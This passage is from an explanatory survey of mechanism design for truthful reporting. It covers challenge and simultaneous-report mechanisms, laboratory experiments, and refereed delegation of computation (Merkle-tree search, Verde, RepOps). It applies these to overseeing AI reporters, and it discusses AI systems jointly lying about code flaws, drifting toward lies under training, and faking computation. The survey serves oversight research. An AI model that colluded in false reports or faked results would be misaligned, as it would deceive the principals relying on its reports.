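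Small doubts no longer undermine this mechanism, because the seller has to report before learning anything from the buyer that could lead it to discount its own signal. With the signals from the first example and an honest buyer, a seller who sees a high signal expects about 13.8 from reporting "high" and −8.8 from reporting "low". Sun proves that the mechanism still works under all small doubts that leave each party nearly certain of its own preferences. The guarantee doesn't cover the second example, where the buyer would defer to the seller.

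The SR mechanism also assumes less about how the parties reason than the challenge mechanism does. In the challenge mechanism, a seller who hears "low" about a high-quality good has just seen the buyer act irrationally. The seller must still trust that buyer to respond rationally to the test offer, or a challenge is too risky. In the SR mechanism, the parties need to believe in each other's rationality only at the start. The buyer alone makes the last choice, and the best choice depends only on how much the buyer values the good, regardless of what the buyer thinks of the seller's report. This weaker assumption is called initial rationalizability.

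With more than two parties, the principal puts them in a fixed order, and each reports its own preferences and those of the party before it. If every pair of reports matches, the principal carries out the agreed outcome. Otherwise, the first party whose report about itself conflicts with the other report about it pays a fine and chooses from a menu of lotteries. The principal designs the menu so that each possible set of preferences has a different favourite. The party that made the other report then gains if that report matches the choice and loses if it doesn't. This takes two stages however many parties there are, whereas the general version of the challenge mechanism needs three stages for each party.

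Large fines can themselves be a weakness. When the buyer in the challenge mechanism refuses the test offer, the two parties hand 18 to an outsider, so both would gain by replacing the contract with a new one. Sun reduces the fines to almost nothing with a technique from Abreu and Matsushima. In another of the thesis's mechanisms that uses this technique, the principal splits the decision into many small parts and takes a separate report for each. If a lie about the whole decision could gain 10, a lie about a thousandth of it could gain only 0.01, and a fine slightly above 0.01 deters it. However, this makes the game much longer, and Sun concedes that how simple such a game is to solve is debatable.

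### Inferring the truth from a choice

In the second stage of the SR mechanism, the buyer gets a choice that someone with a high-quality good would make differently from someone with a low-quality one, and the buyer's answer is taken as the truth. Unlike costly arbitration, this costs almost nothing and requires no expertise, because nobody has to examine the facts.

It also means that the buyer pays the fine after every disagreement, even when the seller caused it. If the seller wrongly says "low" about a high-quality good, an honest buyer loses 1 instead of breaking even. Under costly arbitration, an honest reporter is penalized only if the arbiter makes a mistake.

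More importantly, a test offer can reveal only facts that affect what someone wants. An AI system that always prefers its code to pass review would make the same choice from any menu, whether or not the code was flawed. A principal could sometimes make a flaw matter by asking the firm behind the system for a warranty. Suppose the firm would receive 10 now and pay 50 if anyone broke into the software within a year. If the chance of a break-in were 1% for sound code and 30% for flawed code, the warranty would be worth 9.5 to the firm on sound code and −5 on flawed code. A firm that knew of a flaw would turn it down. But the principal would learn nothing that the AI system knew and the firm did not.

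### When nobody's preferences depend on the facts

In a personal injury case, the plaintiff wants more compensation and the defendant wants to pay less, however serious the injury is. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) explains why the mechanisms described so far can't help a judge in such a case. If each party has the same preferences and can send the same messages whatever the facts are, the parties play the same game in every case, with the same equilibria, so the outcome cannot depend on how serious the injury was.

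The game needs some connection to the facts. In costly arbitration the arbiter provides it, because a true report is more likely than a false one to survive review. Ben-Porath and Lipman study hard evidence, meaning something a party can show only if a claim is true. They find that full implementation is possible only if, whenever the principal wants different outcomes in two situations, at least one party can present different evidence in each. This condition is also sufficient for two parties if monetary transfers can be large enough and a mild technical assumption holds, and with three or more parties even tiny transfers are enough. The principal doesn't need to know what the parties want, and the results hold even if the parties can forge evidence, provided that forgery costs them something.

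Sometimes a person can prove a claim if it is true but can't disprove it if it is false. In an example from Ben-Porath and Lipman, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could make the same random noises. Similarly, a reporter can prove that code has a serious flaw by writing a program that exploits it, but no comparable demonstration shows that code is sound.

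This is still enough to break a joint lie. If both AI systems deny a flaw in the code that each could demonstrate, the principal can offer a bounty of 20 for a working attack. Each system earns only 10 from the lie, so each would rather claim the bounty, and the principal can check the attack by running it. If neither system produces an attack, that suggests the code is sound, but only to the extent that the systems are good at finding and exploiting flaws.

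Whether a system has evidence often depends on luck, though. It may know that some code is weak and still fail to build a working attack. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) analyses this problem using the example of a government awarding a grant for a new vaccine. Firm A's research is of low, medium or high quality, and firm B's is medium. Both firms know this, but the government doesn't know the quality of A's research. It wants A to win only if that quality is high. The evidence is a good candidate vaccine, which firm A has with probability 0.6 if its research is high quality, 0.4 if it is medium and 0 if it is low.

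In this case no mechanism can guarantee the right result. A high-quality firm has a good candidate with probability 0.6. If A is high quality but shows a good candidate only two-thirds of the time that it has one, the candidate appears with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as for a medium-quality firm. The behaviour that correctly gives B the grant when A is medium quality is therefore also an equilibrium when A is high quality. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception, and prove that full implementation is possible if and only if no such deception links two situations that call for different outcomes. Full implementation would be possible in the example if a high-quality firm had a 10% chance of holding a piece of evidence that only high-quality research can produce.

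Their mechanism also catches lies that no single piece of evidence can disprove, by letting one party bet on what another will be able to show. Suppose A's research is medium but A claims that it is high. B could bet that A will fail to show a good candidate, winning 60 if right and losing 40 if wrong. If the claim were true and A showed every good candidate it had, B would break even. But with medium research, A has a good candidate at most 40% of the time, so B gains at least 20 on average. The government can infer from B's willingness to bet that the claim is false. This works with as few as two parties.

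### Reporters that learn by trial and error

All of these results assume parties who work out what the others will do. A simpler agent could play the same game many times, compare what it has earned so far with what other reports would have earned, and shift towards the reports that would have earned more. Economists call this regret minimisation. A version of it powers Pluribus, a poker program that has beaten leading professionals.

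Hart and Mas-Colell showed that when agents learn in this way, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium over time. It doesn't necessarily reach an ordinary equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by departing from its part, given what that part suggests about the others. Every ordinary equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but there may be many more correlated equilibria, and some of them could involve false reports.

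Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, designed a mechanism in which every correlated equilibrium gives the right outcome. Each agent reports everyone's preferences twice, and a random draw decides whose second report counts as the claim and whose first report can challenge it. A challenge usually leads to a test outcome that the challenger likes less than the claimed outcome if the claim is true and more if it is false. The rest of the time, the principal picks an agent at random and follows the preferences that agent reported, which gives everyone a reason to report their preferences honestly. An agent whose claim is challenged by another agent pays more than twice the most it could gain by changing the outcome. In a simulated sale, buyers and sellers who learned by a form of regret minimisation reached the intended result without knowing each other's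 preferences.

The mechanism works only for rules that satisfy Maskin's condition, and Banerjee and colleagues prove that no mechanism could do better. So it can't make the buyer pay 14 or 10 depending on quality, though the SR mechanism can if the players are more sophisticated. It also can't get truthful reports about code from AI systems that want the same outcome whatever the code contains.

An arbiter who can examine the code gives learning agents something to learn from. With 15% of disagreements arbitrated and a bounty of 50, lying earns less than truth whatever the other system does, so no correlated equilibrium includes lying. Two systems that minimised regret would therefore eventually stop lying, but they might take a long time, because truth has an advantage of only 0.25 or 0.55 per case while individual payoffs range from −40 to 60. Ordinary training of a language model isn't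 the same as regret minimisation, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

### Assumptions that an AI reporter may break

The test offer works only if the principal knows the reporter's preferences fairly precisely. An honest buyer of a low-quality good refuses the offer because an even chance of 10 is worth slightly more than a certain 4. A somewhat cautious buyer would take the 4. The mechanism would then record the good as high quality, and in the challenge mechanism the seller would make 15 by challenging an honest report. A developer can't easily tell how an AI system weighs a certain payoff against a gamble, and further training may change how it does so. Evidence and outside arbiters depend less on the reporter's exact preferences, since the principal needs to know only that the bounty and the penalty are large enough to matter.

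The two AI systems may also lack shared knowledge of the facts. They may read the same code and reach different conclusions, and neither may know how much the other noticed. In the SR mechanism, the system in the buyer's position would pay the fine after every honest disagreement, even though it would be at fault in only half of them if the two systems were equally accurate. The mechanism's guarantees hold when doubts about shared knowledge are small, but nobody has shown that current AI systems make few enough errors for this to apply. If one system is much better at the task, the problem that Aghion and colleagues identified also arises, because the weaker system has good reason to defer if it hears the stronger one's answer first. This is a good reason to keep the reports separate, as costly arbitration already does.

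Finally, the fines have to affect behaviour. In the ideal equilibrium of these mechanisms, nobody is fined, because everyone foresees the fines and avoids them. But a model that learns only from the rewards it receives may never encounter a fine if it starts out honest, and then nothing would stop it from drifting towards lies. A developer could deliberately include false reports in training and penalise them, but this would require some arbitration that the theory treats as unnecessary.

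## What happened when people played these mechanisms in the laboratory?

The challenge mechanism relies on three linked predictions. A lying buyer will accept the test offer, so the seller will challenge lies, and the buyer will therefore tell the truth. In a laboratory, economists can observe each step separately, with real money at stake, and see which step fails.

### Buyers who feared being challenged for honesty

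Aghion and Holden, who had helped show that slight doubts can undermine the mechanism, tested it with two experimental economists. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues describe the experiment in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. The participants were 348 students at the University of Melbourne in 2009. Half were buyers and half were sellers, and they played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each round the good was worth either 70 or 20 points to the buyer, with equal probability. Ten points were worth one Australian dollar, and the students earned about A$51 on average for an hour and a half.

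The buyer announced a value of 70 or 20 and paid half of it, 35 or 10, unless the seller called a computerised arbitrator. The arbitrator fined the buyer 25 and offered the good at a new price, 75 if the buyer had announced 70 and 25 if the buyer had announced 20. If the buyer accepted, the seller received the price and the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no sale and the seller also lost 25. In this version the seller could also challenge an announcement of 70, although no sensible buyer would then pay 75 for a good worth at most 70.

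A buyer with a good worth 70 earned 35 by telling the truth if the seller accepted the report. A buyer who lied earned 60 if the seller did not challenge the lie, and 20 if the seller challenged it and the buyer accepted the new offer. An honest buyer lost at least 25 if the seller challenged the report.

In ten of the rounds, both parties knew the value for certain, and the theory predicts no lies. Buyers lied about the high-value good 30.8% of the time, and still about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds. The later steps went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of these lies and only 4.1% of honest high announcements. After a lie, buyers accepted the new offer more than 90% of the time. At these rates, nearly a third of high-value trades would go to the arbitrator, while the theory predicts that none would.

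Given how often sellers actually challenged, lying lowered a buyer's expected earnings from 35 − 60 × 0.041 = 32.5 points to 60 − 40 × 0.934 = 22.6. To find out why so many buyers lied anyway, Aghion and colleagues ran longer sessions with 90 new participants and paid buyers for accurate predictions of what sellers would do. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge 30.4% of honest high announcements and 58.7% of lies, but the actual rates in these sessions were 9.1% and 85%. A buyer who held the average beliefs would expect about 17 points from honesty and about 37 from lying.

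Fear of an unjustified challenge is enough to make a buyer lie. A buyer who is certain that every lie will be caught still does better by lying if they expect sellers to challenge more than a quarter of honest announcements. So the first step of the reasoning failed, although the other two held, because buyers expected sellers to behave less sensibly than the sellers actually did.

Many of the honest buyers were just as pessimistic. In 72.7% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their own predictions implied that lying would have earned them more. Aghion and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty came from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the fines. A principal who saw only the share of true reports would therefore overestimate the mechanism's effect.

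Habitual liars kept lying even as they gained experience. In the longer sessions, 26.7% of buyers lied in all of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of rounds overall, and they told nearly two-thirds of all the lies. A buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers respond to the truth, and each round ends as the buyer expected, with a challenge and a modest profit of 20. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

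This trap doesn't depend on human emotion. An AI system that learns from rewards could also settle on a false report if it rarely tried the true one. The developer would have to make it try both during training, often enough to reveal the difference in reward.

Aghion and colleagues also checked that the fear was causing the lies. They ran sessions with 82 new participants in which the seller could not challenge a high announcement. In the second half of these sessions, buyers who knew the value for certain lied only 7.1% of the time. A code review would do the equivalent by exempting any report of a flaw from penalties, but this is safe only if the reporters have nothing to gain from a false alarm. Aghion and colleagues likewise note that their simpler rules would not work where both parties must be induced to tell the truth.

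Eric Maskin suggested to the experimenters that people who design their own contract would discuss it first, which might calm such fears. The experiment did not allow this discussion. AI reporters could use such a conversation to agree on a lie.

### What a small chance of error did

In the other ten rounds, the buyer and the seller each saw a separate signal of the good's value. The signals were right 95% of the time in some sessions and 90% in others. Here a lie means announcing 20 after a signal that the good is worth 70.

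| Accuracy of each signal | Buyers who lied after a high signal | Lies challenged by sellers with a high signal | Low announcements challenged by sellers with a low signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 90% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

The last column reflects a weakness of the mechanism when the two signals are equally reliable. Suppose a buyer sees a low signal, honestly announces 20 and is challenged. If the buyer assumes the seller is challenging because of a high signal, the two signals cancel out and the good is worth 45 on average, so the offer at 25 looks like a bargain. But if buyers accept such offers, a seller who saw a low signal can also profit from challenging. Buyers in this position accepted 28–30% of the offers in the noisy rounds, compared with 2.4% when the signals were perfect.

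Buyers lied more when signals were noisy, mostly because they expected sellers to challenge lies less often. The share of buyers who thought a seller would always challenge a lie was 42.4% with perfect signals and 25.4% with noisy ones. Sellers actually challenged lies nearly as often with noisy signals as with perfect ones, so lying would still have been a mistake for a buyer with accurate expectations.

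In four more sessions, with 82 people and signals that were 99% accurate, buyers lied about as often as when the signals were 95% accurate. Sellers did make fewer false challenges, about 10% instead of 21%. This is a reason for caution about using a challenge mechanism with AI systems, because two systems reading a large codebase will probably have honest disagreements more often than people who each see a signal that is 99% accurate.

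### Buyers who punished justified challenges

Aghion and colleagues had deliberately made it expensive for buyers to hurt the seller out of spite. A lying buyer who refused the new offer gave up 45 points to make the seller lose 75, or 60 cents for every dollar of damage. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) studied a sale in which spite could cost the buyer much less. The seller first chose how much effort to put into the good, and more effort made it more valuable. The buyer then announced its value, and could understate it by a little or a lot.

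Buyers typically understated the value by a small amount, and sellers seldom challenged these small lies. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused the new offer about 80% of the time, although accepting it would always have earned them more. The sale then fell through and both parties paid large fines. This time the reasoning failed at its last step, which undermined the earlier steps. Sellers were afraid to challenge because buyers would refuse, so buyers could safely lie.

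Careless mistakes can't explain so many refusals, because careless buyers would also have accepted offers they should have refused. Fehr and colleagues had given the participants a questionnaire about revenge two weeks earlier. The buyers whose answers showed the most inclination to take revenge told significantly more small lies, presumably because they knew they would refuse the offer if challenged.

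*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), the published version of this research, adds resentment to the theory. A person who feels wronged will give up some money to make the other person lose more. *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) gives the threshold at which this ruins the mechanism, which is the amount the buyer gives up by refusing divided by the amount the refusal costs the seller. A buyer who is willing to pay more than that per dollar of damage will refuse.

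Suppose a good is worth 200, the buyer announces 180, the test offer is 185 and each fine is 100. The buyer has already lost the first fine, so refusing the offer gives up a profit of only 15. The seller, however, loses 385: the price of 185, the 100 from the buyer's fine, and a fine of 100. Each dollar of harm to the seller therefore costs the buyer about 4 cents. Economists have estimated from the 2014 experiment's data that people will pay between 17 and 46 cents per dollar of harm to punish a justified challenge. That is enough resentment to make the buyer refuse here, but not in Aghion and colleagues' version, where each dollar of harm cost 60 cents.

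Sellers could in principle be just as vengeful as buyers and challenge small lies out of anger, but it would cost them far more. In this example, if the price is half the announced value, a seller who challenges and meets a refusal gives up 90 and pays a fine of 100, while the buyer ends up 210 worse off. The seller loses about 90 cents for every dollar the buyer loses.

The arithmetic also suggests why smaller fines didn't help. Cutting both fines in the example from 100 to 25 raises the price of spite only from 4 to 6 cents. When Fehr and colleagues substantially reduced the fine in their experiment, buyers still refused 65% of offers after small lies, and only 34.5% of announcements were truthful. Some buyers now reported the lowest possible value, accepted the fine and bought the good at the low test price, which makes sense if they expected a challenge whatever they reported.

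Another version gave buyers a lower price if they told the truth. Buyers told fewer small lies and sellers challenged more of them, but buyers still refused many offers. Some buyers overstated the value because they feared that sellers would challenge a truthful report.

When Fehr and colleagues let the pairs choose whether to use the mechanism, only 35% kept the version with the lower price and 36% kept the one with smaller fines. Opting out was reasonable, since the pairs had watched fines destroy the gains from trade. A developer can impose rules on its own models without asking, but it would need the agreement of any outside firm that supplies a reporter and has to pay the fines.

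Fehr and colleagues (2021) eventually did better by using resentment instead of trying to remove it. Their new mechanism makes sellers feel wronged exactly when they should challenge, so the wish to retaliate pushes them to do it. It produced high rates of truth-telling and efficient trade. They argue that designers need to fit a mechanism to its users' feelings as well as to the money at stake.

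This laboratory result is the least likely to carry over to AI systems. A system that pursues only its own reward would take the 15 points. The firm that operates it might still retaliate, and a model trained on human writing might imitate human resentment, though only tests on models can settle whether it does. Small differences in payoff can also lead to wrong choices without any anger. A system that learns slowly or makes occasional errors has little incentive to get a choice right when only 15 points depend on it, even if the same choice is worth 385 to the other side.

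### What changed when both parties reported at once

The simultaneous report (SR) mechanism, in which both parties report before either hears the other, did much better. Chen and colleagues found that it was good at inducing truthful reports, both when the parties knew the facts for certain and when their information was incomplete. It also led to efficient investment in a harder setting, where each party could spend money beforehand to make the trade more valuable but might hold back for fear that the other would take the benefit. Participants told the truth more often than under several other mechanisms from the literature, and the outcomes were more efficient. When participants had a choice, they were willing to use the SR mechanism.

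Simultaneous reporting keeps sellers from deferring to buyers, and it should also help buyers learn to report honestly. Some of the Melbourne buyers kept lying because a liar in the challenge mechanism never sees how a seller would have treated the truth. In the SR mechanism, the seller's report doesn't depend on the buyer's, so a buyer who lies and is contradicted learns that an honest report would have matched. Costly arbitration allows the same learning if the principal shows each reporter the other's report after both have answered, and an AI system could learn from it as well as a person could.

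Mistakes and spite can still cause problems. In the sale from Sun's thesis, if the seller of a high-quality good mistakenly reports "low", an honest buyer loses 1 point and a lying buyer gains 4. A buyer who expects more than one seller in six to make that mistake does better by lying. A buyer whose lie the seller has contradicted can also act out of spite by choosing the coin toss instead of the good, which takes 1 point from the buyer and 24 from the seller. Since the mechanism performed well in the laboratory, neither problem can have been severe there. One plausible reason is that a seller who reports the quality hasn't chosen to punish anyone, so a contradiction may feel less hostile than a challenge.

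Having only two stages may also help the SR mechanism. Aghion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sefton and Yavas on mechanisms that, like one of Sun's, split a decision into many small parts. Versions with 8 and 12 stages performed worse than one with 4, even though only the longer ones gave people the right incentives in theory. People tend to reason through only a few steps, so splitting a decision to shrink the fines might make a mechanism work worse overall.

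Complexity is a problem for the wider family of schemes that pay people according to how their reports compare, because the incentive does nothing if respondents can't see how a report affects their pay. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and found limited and generally weak evidence that they affect truth-telling. In one of the more encouraging studies, Karger and colleagues gave forecasting tasks to 1,284 people. Those paid according to how well they predicted the forecasts of a group of proven experts were more accurate than those who were just asked for their opinion. The experts were a separate group, however, so the study did not test what happens when ordinary respondents are scored against one another and could all benefit from the same false answer.

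### Workers who could all gain from the same lie

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested that situation with 159 people at Texas A&M University in 2021. They put participants in groups of three, with two workers and a "staffer" who made no decisions. Each worker was an expert or a beginner with equal probability and knew only their own type. Both workers reported at the same time, and their reports determined the tasks and salaries. The groups changed every round. Each person played three practice rounds and then ten more, one of which counted for payment. Participants earned $13.61 on average, including $10 for taking part.

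The staffer received $5 if both reports were true, $3 if one was and $1 if neither was. A beginner earned $4 if the other worker claimed to be an expert and $2 if not, regardless of what the beginner reported. Experts earned more by telling the truth, and also earned more when the other worker claimed to be an expert.

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since no beginner gains by lying alone. Everyone claiming expertise is also an equilibrium, and the workers prefer it because two beginners who both lie get $4 each instead of $2, at the staffer's expense. The principal can't avoid this problem by choosing different rules for using the workers' reports. A theorem by Repullo shows that if rules based only on those reports make honesty an equilibrium, whatever the workers know about each other, they also have the equilibrium the workers prefer.

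In the basic version, the two reports had neutral names, "Option A" and "Option B". Both workers chose the expert option in 60.8% of pairs, and two-thirds of the workers chose it in all ten rounds. Beginners gave the truthful report only 20% of the time, even though they had no fixed partner and did not benefit directly from their own lie.

Brown and colleagues then changed only the labels, so that workers had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". Beginners now told the truth 65% of the time. The staffer's earnings rose by about $0.90 per round from $3.27 in the basic version, and the two workers' combined earnings fell by about $1. The money at stake was identical in both versions, so the difference came from people's dislike of stating something false. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of 90 studies with about 40,000 participants, which found that people give up roughly three-quarters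 of what they could gain by lying.

A third version kept the neutral labels but added an option equivalent to declining to answer. If the other worker chose it, a beginner who had falsely claimed expertise earned $2 less than an honest one. This made honesty the safer choice, but beginners' truthful reports rose only to 27%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Few people chose the new option, so a false claim cost about 5 cents on average, far less than the workers gained by lying together.

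Some AI systems might also behave differently when a false answer is an explicit false statement, and a principal could easily phrase its questions that way. But a dislike of lying is a human trait, and a principal should test a model for it before relying on it. The incentive for two reporters to tell the same lie comes from the payoffs, so it could affect any pair that responds to rewards.

The weak effect of the 5-cent risk also matters for costly arbitration. With the bounty of 50 from the software example, arbitrating 25% of disagreements instead of 15% would raise the advantage of reporting truthfully from 0.25 or 0.55 points to 3.75 or 4.25. A principal that expects reporters to learn from experience has good reason to pay for the extra arbitration.

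### Why bargaining over a split is different

Older experiments on arbitration dealt with bargaining. Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel (1992), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, had pairs of people negotiate over money and sent them to arbitration if they couldn't agree. The pairs had fewer disputes when disputes cost them more, and far fewer when there was no arbitrator and a dispute destroyed the whole sum. They also had fewer disputes when the arbitrator's award was harder to predict, which suggests that they disliked risk.

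They also compared two forms of arbitration. In the conventional form, the arbitrator can impose any settlement, including a compromise. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one of the two parties' offers, which ought to discourage extreme demands and help the parties settle. But final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as the conventional form.

Final-offer arbitration closely resembles the scheme for AI reports because the arbiter in both must uphold one side. But two negotiators who each want 60 out of 100 can settle on 50 each, whereas two conflicting reports about a flaw have no true middle position. Agreement is also enough for bargaining to succeed but not for reporting, since two reporters who agree may be telling the same lie.

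The lessons about cost and uncertainty can therefore mislead when applied to AI reporters. A labour mediator might welcome an expensive and unpredictable arbitrator because both sides will try harder to settle. With AI reporters, an unreliable arbiter might make disputes rarer only by discouraging honest systems from contradicting false reports.

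## Can arbitration verify a computation that an AI system was asked to run?

An unreliable arbiter is less of a worry when the claim is about a computation, such as "This is the output of model *M* on input *x*", because anyone who has the program and the input can run it again. A company that rents computing power may well want to check such claims, since the provider might have run a smaller, cheaper model, or stopped a training run early and charged for the full run.

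A client that delegates a job usually lacks the computing power to check the result by rerunning it. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method in which the client gives the same job to several providers and can work out the correct result if at least one of them is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), calls this refereed delegation. The providers are the reporters, and the arbiter is a referee who redoes only a tiny part of the work. The prototype, Quin, handled Windows programs and ran on live cloud servers.

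### Finding the step where two runs part

A computation is a series of steps, each of which changes the machine's state (the contents of its memory). The program determines each next state from the current one. If two providers start from the same state and finish with different results, then at some step they must have moved from the same state to different states, and at least one of them did that step wrongly.

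Suppose a job takes 1,048,576 (2^20) steps. The referee asks both providers for the state after step 524,288. If their answers match, the referee searches the second half of the run. If they differ, it searches the first half. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step is left. The providers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, so the referee runs that step to see who is right.

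An honest provider can't lose this contest, even if the other provider lies during the search. The range under search always starts with a state that both providers accept, which must be correct because the honest provider accepts it, and ends with a state that they dispute. The last step therefore starts from a correct state, and the honest provider has computed that step correctly.

Doubling the number of steps in the job adds one round to the search, so a billion steps take 30 rounds and a trillion take 40.

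A single state can fill many gigabytes, so the providers send hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, 32 bytes long in the SHA-256 standard, and finding two different sets of data with the same hash is practically impossible. Before the search begins, each provider also commits to its whole run with a single hash. It hashes every state, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.

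For about a million states, the tree has 20 levels of pairs. The referee can search down the tree by asking both providers at each level for the two hashes below the current one, checking that each pair combines correctly, and moving to the first hash where the providers differ. The search takes 80 hashes in total, or about 2.5 kilobytes. A second tree inside each state lets the referee check only the piece of memory that the disputed step uses.

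Commitments matter more when many providers compete. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) points out that a simple knockout tournament fails because the parties can lie during the search. For instance, a saboteur could submit the correct result and then lose on purpose. Checking every answer against the committed tree prevents this, but each step then takes much more computation than the instruction itself, and storing one entry per step can become impractical for long computations.

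Because arbitration takes the referee so little work, the principal can arbitrate every disagreement and has little to gain by breaking its promise to do so. The referee is also practically 100% accurate. The same approach works when providers answer queries to a fixed source instead of running a program. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), the referee settles the first disagreement with a single query, which is useful for comparing models whose workings are hidden.

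### Paying both providers to do the work

Canetti and colleagues assume that at least one provider is honest. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) instead give both providers a financial reason to be honest. Under their Minimal Refereed Mechanism, each provider privately sends the client its answer, the number of steps it took and the root of its Merkle tree. If the two reports match, the client pays each provider the cost of the work plus a small surplus. If they differ, the referee declares each provider a winner or a loser. A winner gets slightly more than twice the largest payment for matching reports, and a loser gets nothing.

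When the roots differ, the referee walks down the two trees, and a provider whose hashes don't combine correctly loses at once. Otherwise the referee reaches the first piece of memory on which the runs disagree. If that piece belongs to the starting state, the referee compares it with the input. If it belongs to a later state, the referee asks for the relevant piece of the previous state and computes one step from it. When the roots match but the answers or the running times don't, the referee checks where the program halted, because a correct run halts in its last state and not before.

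Suppose the job costs 100, answering the referee's questions costs at most 1, and the surplus is 10. The formula in the paper then sets the payment for agreement at 110 and the payment for winning a dispute at 2 × 101 + 2 × 10 = 222. The two providers could agree on a fake result and do no work. A provider's profit after costs is:

| | The other provider is honest | The other provider submits the agreed fake |
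|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 10 | at least 121 |
| Submits the agreed fake | 0 | 110 |

Doing the work has the higher payoff in both columns, so the joint lie is no longer an equilibrium, as with the larger bounty in the software example.

Two dishonest providers might also submit different fakes, each hoping to win the dispute. The winner saves at most the 101 that honest work would have cost, while the loser gives up at least 121. Faking is therefore worthwhile only for a provider that wins at least about 1.2 times as often as it loses, and they can't both do that. Nor can a provider guess the root of a Merkle tree without doing the computation.

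Kong and colleagues prove full implementation, meaning that both providers compute honestly in every equilibrium. The client then only has to compare two short reports. It must still be able to arbitrate, but the time and memory needed grow only logarithmically with the job's length and memory. Earlier schemes based on similar payments required the client to be able to run the whole program, and it occasionally did. The providers do more work than before, because keeping the tree up to date multiplies the computation for the job by roughly the logarithm of its memory size.

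The proof assumes that the providers can talk to each other but can't make binding deals. In the example, they earn a total of 220 if they lie together, and about 121 if one does the work and betrays the other. Two providers that could sign a contract to share the money would therefore keep lying, and so would two that belonged to the same firm.

Honesty is also not always the best reply to a dishonest partner. If one provider stops halfway and submits what it has, the other can win by computing one step further. Kong and colleagues accept this because it can't happen in equilibrium, but it might happen while providers are still learning how to respond to the payments.

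### Narrowing a dispute about a neural network

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), most of them at the company Gensyn, adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. They wanted an alternative to cryptographic proofs, which let a single untrusted provider prove that it ran a program correctly. By their account, producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Proving one training step takes about 15 minutes for a network with 125 million parameters, which is small by the standards of language models.

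Verde searches in two stages because searching every machine instruction would be impractical for a neural network. The first stage finds the training step at which the two runs first differ. A training step processes a batch of data and then adjusts the model's parameters. Hashing a model with 8 billion parameters takes around 15 seconds, so saving and hashing the model after every step would be too slow. Instead, the providers save only occasional checkpoints and rerun the disputed part.

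In a run of a million training steps with 100 checkpoints, comparing the providers' checkpoint hashes narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. The providers rerun those steps with 100 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 100 steps, and then rerun those 100 to find the first step where their results differ. In total, they repeat only about 1% of the run. In Verde, the providers send all the hashes for each set of checkpoints at once, because there are so few that a binary search would only add rounds of communication.

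Saving more checkpoints reduces rerunning but takes more storage. With 20 per level, the providers repeat up to 6% of the run and store a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 100 per level, they store several terabytes.

The second stage looks inside the disputed training step. A neural network is a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications, that pass their results to one another. Each provider hashes the inputs and outputs of every operator, and the referee finds the first one on which they differ. Most kinds of disagreement require no calculation:

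- If the providers disagree about which operator belongs there, or how it connects to the others, the referee looks at the client's own description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against the agreed checkpoint or the output of an earlier operator.
- If they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output, the referee runs that operator.

Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. The referee can reduce this further by splitting a large operator into smaller ones. The same method works when the providers are using a model as well as when they are training one.

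### Identical programs with different results

All of this assumes that two honest providers get exactly the same numbers, but on different hardware they often don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives the same result. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total, 100.8, rounds to 101.

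The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models split long sums into parts and compute the parts at the same time. Different GPU designs combine these parts in different orders, so their results can differ slightly. Even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. Two honest providers would then end up in a dispute, and the referee might rule against one of them only because they used different GPUs.

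Arun and colleagues' remedy is RepOps, a library of operators that always add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, every entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries at the same time but carries out each individual sum in a fixed sequence. It also fixes the random numbers that a program uses. The GPU is less free to divide up the work, so programs take longer. Compared with standard software, RepOps added this much time:

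| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion parameters) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion parameters) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

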